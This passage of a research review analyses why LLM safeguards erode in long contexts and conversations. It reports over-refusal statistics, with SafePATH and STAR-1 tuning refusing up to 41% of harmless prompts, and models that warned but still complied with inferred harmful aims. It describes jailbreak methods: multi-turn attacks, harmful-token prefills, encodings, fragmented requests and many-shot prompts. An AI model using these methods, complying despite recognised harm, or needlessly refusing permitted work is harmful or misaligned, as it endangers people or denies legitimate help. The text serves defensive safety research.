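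Suppose someone writes on Monday that they want to hurt a former colleague. On Thursday, in a new chat, they ask how to find out when a person usually leaves work. That question has many ordinary explanations, and the model's context won't include the threat unless a note carries it over from Monday's chat.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who ask Thursday's question mean harm, and that those people are 500 times as likely as the others to have made a threat like Monday's. By Bayes' theorem, the note then raises the probability of harmful intent from 0.01% to about 5%. That is high enough to justify withholding the answer, but about 19 in 20 people with such a note would still mean no harm, so a cautious reply makes more sense than treating the user as an attacker.

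Like a rule restored after compaction, a safety summary puts a small piece of earlier text back where the model can use it. Both depend on the model that decides what to keep. OpenAI had the summaries rated more than 4,000 times, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that nearly every summary was slightly imprecise, or that about one in six got the lowest score, if that is 1, and the rest were perfect. The ratings also don't measure how many warnings the system missed, because only summaries that were written could be rated.

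In OpenAI's tests of ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses ChatGPT wrote with the summaries and those it wrote without them. This suggests that the summaries rarely made ChatGPT needlessly cautious, though a small group of users could have had a much worse experience without noticeably changing the average.

### Gains without a baseline

OpenAI reported how much the May updates improved ChatGPT's safe responses in simulated high-risk conversations, but not how often the responses were safe before or after. If "improved by 50%" means the share of safe responses grew by half, that share can't have been above 67% before the update, because otherwise it would have passed 100% afterwards. The table gives this upper limit for all four results. The last column shows what each gain would mean if the earlier share had been 40%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

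| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible earlier share | Share after the update, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 60% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 46% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 56% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 61% |

On this reading, ChatGPT failed at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm before the update. It might still fail many of them, or almost none. If OpenAI instead meant that unsafe responses fell by 50%, their earlier share could have been anything. A fall from 4% to 2%, for example, would match that claim. The first reading fits OpenAI's wording better.

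These figures depend heavily on the test. A model that is already 95% reliable can't give 50% more safe responses, so either the May test was much harder than the one behind the 95% figure, or reliability had fallen in the meantime. A harder test is more likely, since OpenAI says it designed the May evaluations around challenging cases. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

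The four gains also measure different things. The results across several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT at the time. In those tests, a model without a summary lacks the earlier warning, so a bad answer doesn't mean that its safety training has weakened. In a single long conversation, the warning is normally still in the context, and a failure means that the model didn't use it enough. That is closer to the problem OpenAI described in 2025, but in that example the suicidal intent was explicit and the model's response got worse. The May tests mostly concern requests that become alarming only in light of what came before.

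### Cisco's comparison of single prompts and conversations

In *Proprietary Problems*, a study by the networking and security company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared how closed models from five developers respond to single prompts and to attacks over several turns. They tested each of 15 models and model settings with 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. An attack succeeded if it achieved the attacker's objective under Cisco's scoring.

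The table gives the attack success rates for ten of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
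| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

All five Claude models had failure rates between 11% and 16% in the multi-turn test. Unlike most of the other models, the three Nova models failed less often in conversations than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn failure rate, despite failing a third of the single prompts. A buyer would rank GPT-5.4 far ahead of Nova 2 Lite based on single prompts alone, but far behind it based on conversations alone.

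Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, but these came from about 97 conversations. If the attacks were independent, GPT-5.4's 25% attack success rate would have a margin of error of about 4 points. If attacks in the same conversation always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about 9 points. In either case, the rise from 2.7% is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the Claude models could be due to chance.

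Cisco sells products that test and protect AI systems, so it benefits if customers conclude that models aren't safe enough by themselves. Its team also defined what counted as a successful attack and chose the prompts, partly because they were known to work as attacks. The success rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Among types of request with at least 50 attacks, they ranged from 4% to 61%. Conley and Chang acknowledge that the results don't estimate how common such failures are in real use.

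They also tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have. In an interview for Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said that these protections reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. That is plausible, but this study didn't measure how much they reduce it.

Cisco found a similar pattern in an earlier study of eight open models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and their success rate reached 93% against Mistral Large-2 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

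### More attempts or weaker safeguards

A higher success rate in conversations doesn't by itself show erosion, because an attacker who gets a refusal can try again. At GPT-5.4's single-prompt rate of 2.7%, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 13% of the time, and ten would 24% of the time. About ten such attempts would therefore produce its multi-turn rate without any erosion. The same calculation gives about seven attempts for Gemini 3 Pro, and about five for GPT-5.2, both Claude Opus models and Grok without reasoning.

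These figures show only that repetition could explain the increase, because real attempts aren't independent. If a model always refuses a particular request, repeating it won't help an attacker.

An attacker can also learn from each refusal why the model refused and write a better request, which might work just as well in a new conversation. That would be a real weakness for anyone defending a product, but the attack may have succeeded because the request improved, without any change in the model.

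The Nova results show that Cisco's two tests differ in more than the number of attempts. Extra attempts can't lower an attack's chance of success, yet all three Nova models resisted attacks much better in conversations than in single prompts. The single prompts may have included forms of attack that work unusually well on these models. Or the models may become more likely to refuse after a few hostile messages, in which case a longer context makes them safer. Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal, and it can't distinguish these possibilities.

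The version of Grok with reasoning had a single-prompt attack success rate about 30% lower than the version without it, and a multi-turn rate about half as high. Two independent single-prompt attempts would be enough to account for the multi-turn rate with reasoning, compared with five without it. Reasoning therefore seems to help more in a conversation than on a single prompt. This fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that reasoning models were less affected by errors in their own history, although a reasoning model might also be better at recognizing a persistent attacker.

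The same confound affects conversations with people in distress, even though they aren't attacking the model. If someone returns to the subject of suicide 100 times, the model has 100 chances to respond badly. Even if the risk of a bad response never rises from one exchange to the next, most of the failures would come after the first few exchanges, because most of the exchanges do. To the user, the safeguard would seem to have worked at first and then failed.

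### A test that would separate them

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by pursuing the same set of harmful goals under four conditions and counting a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds.

| Condition | Attempts | Tester sees earlier replies | Model sees earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 | No | No |
| Repeated prompts, each in a new conversation | 5 | No | No |
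| Adapted prompts, each in a new conversation | 5 | Yes | No |
| One continuous conversation | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Each condition changes one thing from the one before. The difference between the first two is the effect of extra attempts, and the difference between the second and third is the effect of adapting to refusals. Only the difference between the last two can show whether the conversation itself changed the model's behavior. If Gemini 3 Pro reached 70% in the third condition, its 73% in Cisco's test would be almost entirely due to repeated and adapted attempts, but if it reached 30%, most of the rise would come from the conversation history.

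A message such as "now do the same for the second one" means nothing in a new conversation, so the tester would have to restate the whole request, which might make its purpose more obvious. Some of the measured effect of history would then come from requests being harder to recognize in pieces, rather than from weaker safety training. To check for this, the tester could also put the same complete request after a harmless conversation of equal length. If the model complied more often there than in a new conversation, the cause would be length or the number of turns, since the history would contain neither an attack nor part of the request.

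A developer could adapt the test for erosion in agents to conversations with distressed users. It would compare the model's responses to the same message from late in a conversation, given either the full history or only a short, accurate note of what the user had disclosed. If the responses were worse with the full history, the conversation would have weakened the safeguards in the way OpenAI described. The safety summaries already provide notes of this kind, so OpenAI has most of what it needs to run the test.

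## Lengths and compositions that safety training rarely covers

Safety training may fail in long contexts because the training examples were short. If so, the problem comes from the developer's choice of data, and adding long examples should fix it.

### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a general version of this explanation, called mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to understand and answer many kinds of input that it was never trained to refuse. When a harmful request takes one of those forms, the model can still answer it but may fail to refuse.

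One clear example is an encoding that turns ordinary text into what looks like random letters and digits. Claude v1.3 refused a request in plain English but answered the same request in this encoding. It had probably learned to read the encoding during pretraining, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests written that way.

Wei and colleagues distinguish mismatched generalization from competing objectives, where a prompt sets safety training against something else the model learned to do, such as following instructions. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tested. That figure covers both ideas, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from mismatched generalization.

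They also argue that larger models won't solve the problem and may make it worse, because a model that learns more from pretraining has more abilities that safety training didn't cover. Safety mechanisms would have to become as sophisticated as the model itself, a condition they call safety-capability parity. For example, extending a model's context window from 8,000 tokens to a million allows a huge range of new inputs, and refusals learned on short prompts may not carry over to them.

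This explanation is too easy to apply after the fact, since any failure can count as a case that safety training didn't reach. A proper test would specify the uncovered inputs in advance, add them to the training, and check whether the failures stop. The *LongSafety* project of 2024 came close to this when it found that long safety examples helped and short ones didn't. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, similarly found that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages, and the company had to collect safety data for each one.

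Combinations of familiar inputs may also fall outside the training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that attack techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training. If so, testing an agent separately on long inputs, tool use and hostile users can't establish that it is safe when they occur together.

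### How long the training examples are

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, now more than two years old, describes in unusual detail how Meta trained a model for long inputs. Near the end of pretraining, Meta extended the context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the model learned to use long inputs. Meta then found that supervised fine-tuning on short examples alone made the model significantly worse at long tasks.

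Reading and labeling very long texts is tedious for people, so Meta mostly used earlier Llama models to write long training examples. These examples were 16,000 to 128,000 tokens long and covered questions about documents, summaries, and reasoning about code. A training mixture with only 0.1% long examples gave the best results across short and long tasks together.

If that share refers to the number of examples, long examples make up a larger share of the tokens. For instance, if long examples average 40,000 tokens and the others average 800, one long example in a thousand supplies about 5% of all the tokens.

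After supervised fine-tuning, Meta used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. Meta used only short contexts in this stage because it found that doing so didn't harm performance on long tasks. It also added adversarial examples to the DPO data to reinforce safety, and these were presumably short too. After such training, a model can still be able to summarize a long document without having learned to refuse a harmful request at the end of one.

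Meta added long-context safety examples during supervised fine-tuning to counter many-shot jailbreaking, but its description doesn't give their number or length. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a Llama model that fails at 100,000 tokens is past the lengths its safety training covered or is failing despite training at that length. Most studies of padding and long conversations have the same limitation, because the researchers could see how refusals changed with length but not which lengths the developers had trained on.

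### Refusals in the first few tokens

Safety training can also be narrow in where it acts within a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the pretrained models they came from. They gave both versions the same harmful questions and the same harmful answers, and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

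D = Σ_v p(v) · ln(p(v) / b(v))

Here p(v) and b(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the pretrained model, respectively, give to token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible openings, a refusal and a compliant answer. If the pretrained model refuses 10% of the time and the chat model 99% of the time, the divergence is about 2.2. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

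The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Safety training had changed how the models began their answers much more than how they continued a harmful answer.

An experiment with the pretrained models shows why changing the opening of a reply is almost enough to make a model refuse. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 test questions, and Gemma to 85%. When the researchers started each reply with a short apology and the beginning of a refusal, these rates fell to 2% and 1%. The models had already learned from pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

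The reverse also held when the researchers started the chat model's reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the model write the rest. The table shows the share of harmful replies before and after the additional training described below.

| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Llama 2 7B Chat | After additional training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 3% |
| 10 | 52% | 3% |
| 20 | 56% | 3% |
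| 40 | 57% | 5% |

Without a harmful beginning, the chat model's rate was close to zero. Most of the loss came within the first five tokens.

Training could lead to this because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.8, which gives the whole answer a probability of 0.4. If training reduces the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the whole answer's probability falls to 0.0008. The model now looks safe, but if anything else supplies the first token, the harmful continuation still has a probability of 0.8.

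Ordinary training data does little to correct this. People who write example replies don't start with half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad beginning, so it gets little practice recovering from one.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. They used 256 harmful questions, and half the time the refusal followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The rest of the time it came at once. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. Training on this mix produced the low rates in the last column of the table, and the model's win rate against an older model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. They had to add this training to the finished chat model because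 Meta had not published the procedure it used to make Llama 2 safe.

### Consequences in the middle of a task

A token's position in a reply is different from its position in the context. Every turn in a chat starts a new reply, so the model gets another chance to open with a refusal however long the conversation is. Shallow training alone therefore isn't a reason to expect refusals to weaken by turn 50.

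Safety training acts most strongly near the start of a reply, which matters more when the harm becomes apparent partway through a long one. Someone might ask for a plan that looks harmless for its first 500 tokens. By the time the model reaches the harmful step, it is well past the start, and everything it has written so far is an example of helping.

Agents may face this problem often. Their replies tend to begin with a tool call or the next step of a plan, which leaves no natural place for an opening apology. This could help explain why the open models that Gupta and colleagues tested made tool calls for requests they had refused in chat. However, the delayed refusals that Hadeliya and colleagues found show that agents sometimes stop partway through a harmful task. Meta's testers found that once a Llama 3 model had started to give harmful answers in a conversation, it could have difficulty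 recovering, and they expected this to happen more often as contexts grew (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*).

A model's activations may still indicate that a reply has become harmful. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and examined the activations there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to distinguish at these markers as the replies grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the reply's ordinary tokens. In these models, the signal of harm seems to get stronger as the reply grows, but the model doesn't use it until something resembles the start of a new turn.

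Better training can extend the effect further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages on how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Over the first 128 tokens, staged training produced about three times as much total suppression. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. These results and those of Qi and colleagues cover roughly the first hundred tokens of a reply, about a paragraph, while a long agent run can contain thousands of times as much text.

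### Harmful aims scattered in fragments

Safety training mostly uses requests that state what the user wants. In a long context, a model may instead have to infer a harmful aim from information scattered across the text. Fu and colleagues found in a control test that recent models rarely fulfill a harmful request stated outright in a long text. Their main experiment tests requests whose harmful aim the model has to infer.

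A model split each of the same 100 harmful requests in three ways. In the simplest version, two fragments each supply half of the request. In another, three fragments form a chain in which each one is needed to interpret the next. In the hardest, the reader has to connect four fragments by inferring an idea that none of them mentions. Another model checked that no single fragment gave away the whole request and that the fragments together were enough to recover it. Nearly all the split requests passed.

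The researchers gave 15 models the fragments either alone or scattered at random through books in prompts of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question. As in the control test, the safe share includes refusals, partial answers and confused answers. Each of the three columns for inferred aims averages results across the three kinds of fragments.

| Model | Stated aim, 64,000 tokens | Inferred aim, fragments only | Inferred aim, 16,000 tokens | Inferred aim, 64,000 tokens |
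|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 99% | 89% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (thinking) | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Average of all 15 models | 95% | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Safety drops mainly because the model has to infer the aim. With no surrounding text, the average share of safe responses falls from 100% when the aim is stated to 55% when it must be inferred. Adding 16,000 tokens of text lowers the share by another 12 points, and extending the text to 64,000 tokens lowers it by one more.

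The averages also combine opposite trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-oss-20b became much less safe as the text grew, Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, and Qwen3-Next became safer. Each figure for a single model comes from 300 prompts based on 100 requests, so differences of 5 or 10 points could be due to chance, but most of these trends are larger.

A model can get an unsafe score only if it has recovered the harmful aim. Failing to assemble the fragments would therefore raise the safe share, so it can't explain why that share fell. The researchers made harmless versions of the same puzzles to check how often models could assemble the fragments. GPT-oss-20b solved 95% to 100% of these at every length, so its safe responses to the harmful versions probably weren't failures to assemble the fragments.

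### Why models help with aims they have inferred

A model might comply because it didn't recognize the aim as harmful, or because it recognized the harm and went ahead anyway. To tell these apart, Fu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b, which has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. The table shows the results for inferred aims in 16,000 tokens of text.

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Did not recognize the harm | Warned but complied |
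|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 73% | 20% |
| Medium | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| High | 76% | 13% | 10% |

Most of the improvement came from recognizing the harm more often, but the division between failing to recognize harm and ignoring it is approximate, because the written reasoning may not reflect everything that determined the answer. More reasoning also helped the larger GPT-oss-120b, especially in long contexts. At 64,000 tokens, its share of safe responses rose from 12% with low effort to 40% with medium and 63% with high. With the fragments alone, it rose from 72% with low effort to 92% with high. A user who lowers the effort setting to save money on long documents may lose a lot of safety without noticing.

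These results fit mismatched generalization well. The models had learned to refuse harmful requests that were stated directly and to draw conclusions from scattered text, but they had little training in refusing a harmful request they had to piece together themselves.

Familiar wording may also account for some of the gap. The stated requests came word for word from the well-known AdvBench set, while the fragments were newly written. A model that had partly learned to recognize the AdvBench sentences would look safer on the stated requests than it was. The researchers found a similar gap with requests from HarmBench, but that is also a well-known public set. A better control would state each request in full but in new words. If models complied with the reworded requests almost as often as with the fragments, the problem would be unfamiliar wording rather than a failure to draw inferences.

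### Safety tuning and needless refusals

Training a model to be safe while it reasons helped with requests whose aim the model had to infer, but it had a major drawback. Fu and colleagues tested two of these training methods, SafePATH and STAR-1, on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They also counted how often each version of the model refused harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals.

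| Version | Safe, stated aim | Safe, inferred aim | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 34% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 82% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55% | 36.4% |

A tester who used only stated requests would have concluded that both methods had solved the problem. But when the aim had to be inferred, 18% of SafePATH's responses and 45% of STAR-1's were still unsafe.

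The needless refusals also make the gains hard to interpret, because a model that refuses more of everything will look safer on any harmful request. If each method had only made the model refuse at random, often enough to match its new refusal rate on harmless prompts, the safe share for inferred aims would have risen from 34% to about 61% for SafePATH and 58% for STAR-1. SafePATH did much better than that, so it seems to have made the model better at recognizing harmful aims. STAR-1 did slightly worse, so indiscriminate refusal could explain its whole gain. The comparison is rough because XSTest's short prompts tend to sound harmful, and a model might refuse fewer of the neutral questions in the fragment test.

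Scattered evidence is also a problem for safety summaries like those in ChatGPT. They can carry a warning from one conversation to another, but only if the model that writes them recognizes what the evidence means when taken together.

### What training does to the many-shot curve

Safety training rarely covers the prompts used in many-shot jailbreaking, which contain hundreds of harmful examples. Developers can add such prompts to the training data and use the power law to describe the benefit precisely. Training could change any of the law's parameters: the starting height C, the slope α and the floor K. The table continues the earlier invented example, with C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

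| Change | Probability of a harmful answer at 256 examples | Examples needed to reach 54% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 256 |
| C doubled to 20 | 29% | 1,024 |
| α halved to 0.25 | 8% | 65,536 |
| K raised to 2.5 | 4% | Never reaches it |

Doubling C quadruples the number of examples an attacker needs. At about 250 tokens per example, the prompt would grow from 64,000 tokens to 256,000, which would still fit easily in a million-token window. Halving α instead would raise the requirement to about 16 million tokens. Raising K to 2.5 limits the probability to about 8%, however long the prompt is.

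Unfortunately, Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mainly raised C. Neither α nor K changed much.

They then trained on the attack itself, fine-tuning a model to give harmless replies to prompts containing up to 10 harmful examples. In tests with up to 30 examples, the curve started higher but its slope barely changed. Reinforcement learning on prompts with up to 10 examples had the same effect on a smaller version of Claude 2.0, even when such prompts made up half of the training mix.

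Fine-tuning taught the model to give the harmless answer by default. When the examples in the prompt were harmless, the model was likely to give that answer from the start, and further examples no longer made a difference. But it could still pick up the harmful pattern from a prompt.

Training that makes an attack need more examples may be enough in practice if the context window is short, because the attacker runs out of room. Anil and colleagues doubted that this protection would last. They found that combining the examples with another kind of attack raised the probability of a harmful answer at every length they tested, so an attacker could use such combinations to cancel some of the protection from training.

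### Two claims of success

Meta reported a much better result with Llama 3. It fine-tuned the models on examples in which safe behavior follows a series of unsafe responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* claims that this neutralized many-shot attacks, even those containing 256 examples, with little or no increase in needless refusals.

The evidence for this claim is violation rates on Meta's internal benchmarks, which the company acknowledges outsiders can't reproduce. Meta didn't report a slope, so a low violation rate at 256 examples could mean that training flattened the curve, or only that it raised the starting point far enough. In the invented case, raising C from 10 to 80 would reduce the probability at 256 examples to 0.7%, but the probability would still reach 29% at 4,096. Meta also had no harmless prompts in the many-shot format, so it couldn't measure needless refusals where its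 new training was most likely to cause them.

Outside tests only partly support the claim. In Kim and colleagues' tests with a neutral instruction, Llama 3.1 70B resisted up to roughly 256 examples but complied with most requests at roughly 512. However, 512 examples also reached the limit of its context window, where models can fail for other reasons. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers kept getting more probable as examples were added, which suggests that Meta's training lowered their initial probability more than it changed how quickly that probability rose.

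Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who had worked with Anil on the original study, did measure the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 training examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended with an appropriate reply. They then tested the model on four sets of attacks, two of them from sources they hadn't used in training. The table gives the share of appropriate replies at the maximum number of shots, with a range where two judges disagreed.

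| Attack set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, source used in training | 54% to 56% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, first new source | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, second new source | 78% to 79% | 96% |
| Insults to the user | 3% to 4% | 97% to 100% |

The first column already casts doubt on how well Meta's protection works in its smaller models, since none of these attacks used more than 48 examples. The insults may be a special case, because the questions were harmless and Meta's safety training may not have covered them.

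Fine-tuning also flattened the curve, which Anil and colleagues could not do. In three of the four sets, additional examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely, and in the sets from new sources they made it slightly less likely. One would expect this if the model had learned that a long series of harmful examples usually comes before a refusal, a case that the theorem of Wolf and colleagues doesn't cover.

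Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference mainly to their training data, in which half of the attacks disguised the labels that mark who is speaking. But the two studies also tested different things. The table compares both with Meta's study.

| Study | Examples per training prompt | Examples per test prompt | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Up to 10 | Up to 30 | Almost unchanged |
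| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Not stated | 256 | Not reported |
| *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* | 8 to 65 | Up to 48 | Much flatter |

Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as those they had trained on, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested only lengths that their training had covered. Their result shows that a model can learn to resist the attack at lengths seen in training, but not whether that resistance extends to longer prompts, the question mismatched generalization raises.

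In the remaining set, the curve still sloped downward after fine-tuning. They extrapolated it and estimated that the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered a prompt of that length out of reach because they gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. According to Meta's report, the window is 128,000 tokens, so the prompt would fit and the prediction could be tested.

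The side effects were mild compared with those of SafePATH and STAR-1. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned a new task from examples in the prompt just as well. The second result is encouraging because suppressing the attack risked removing that ability. In long harmless conversations, however, judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery think a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

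### Warnings added to the prompt

A developer can also change the model's input instead of the model itself. Anil and colleagues reduced the success rate of a 205-shot attack from 61% to 2% by placing a written warning around the prompt, while examples of refusals reduced it only to 54%. The two defenses performed similarly on shorter prompts.

The warning may have worked better because part of it came right after the final question, whereas the refusals came hundreds of examples earlier. But their content also differed, and the experiment can't separate the effects of position and content.

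The warning's effect on ordinary use is unknown. Anil and colleagues wanted only to find out whether any defense of this kind could stop the attack, and they left this question for later work. Many legitimate prompts also contain long series of examples, such as a hundred customer complaints with the right category for each. A warning about manipulation after every such prompt might lead the model to treat harmless examples as manipulation, especially if the complaints mention threats or fraud. To measure this, a developer could add the warning to a large set of ordinary many-example prompts and count the additional refusals and wrong answers.
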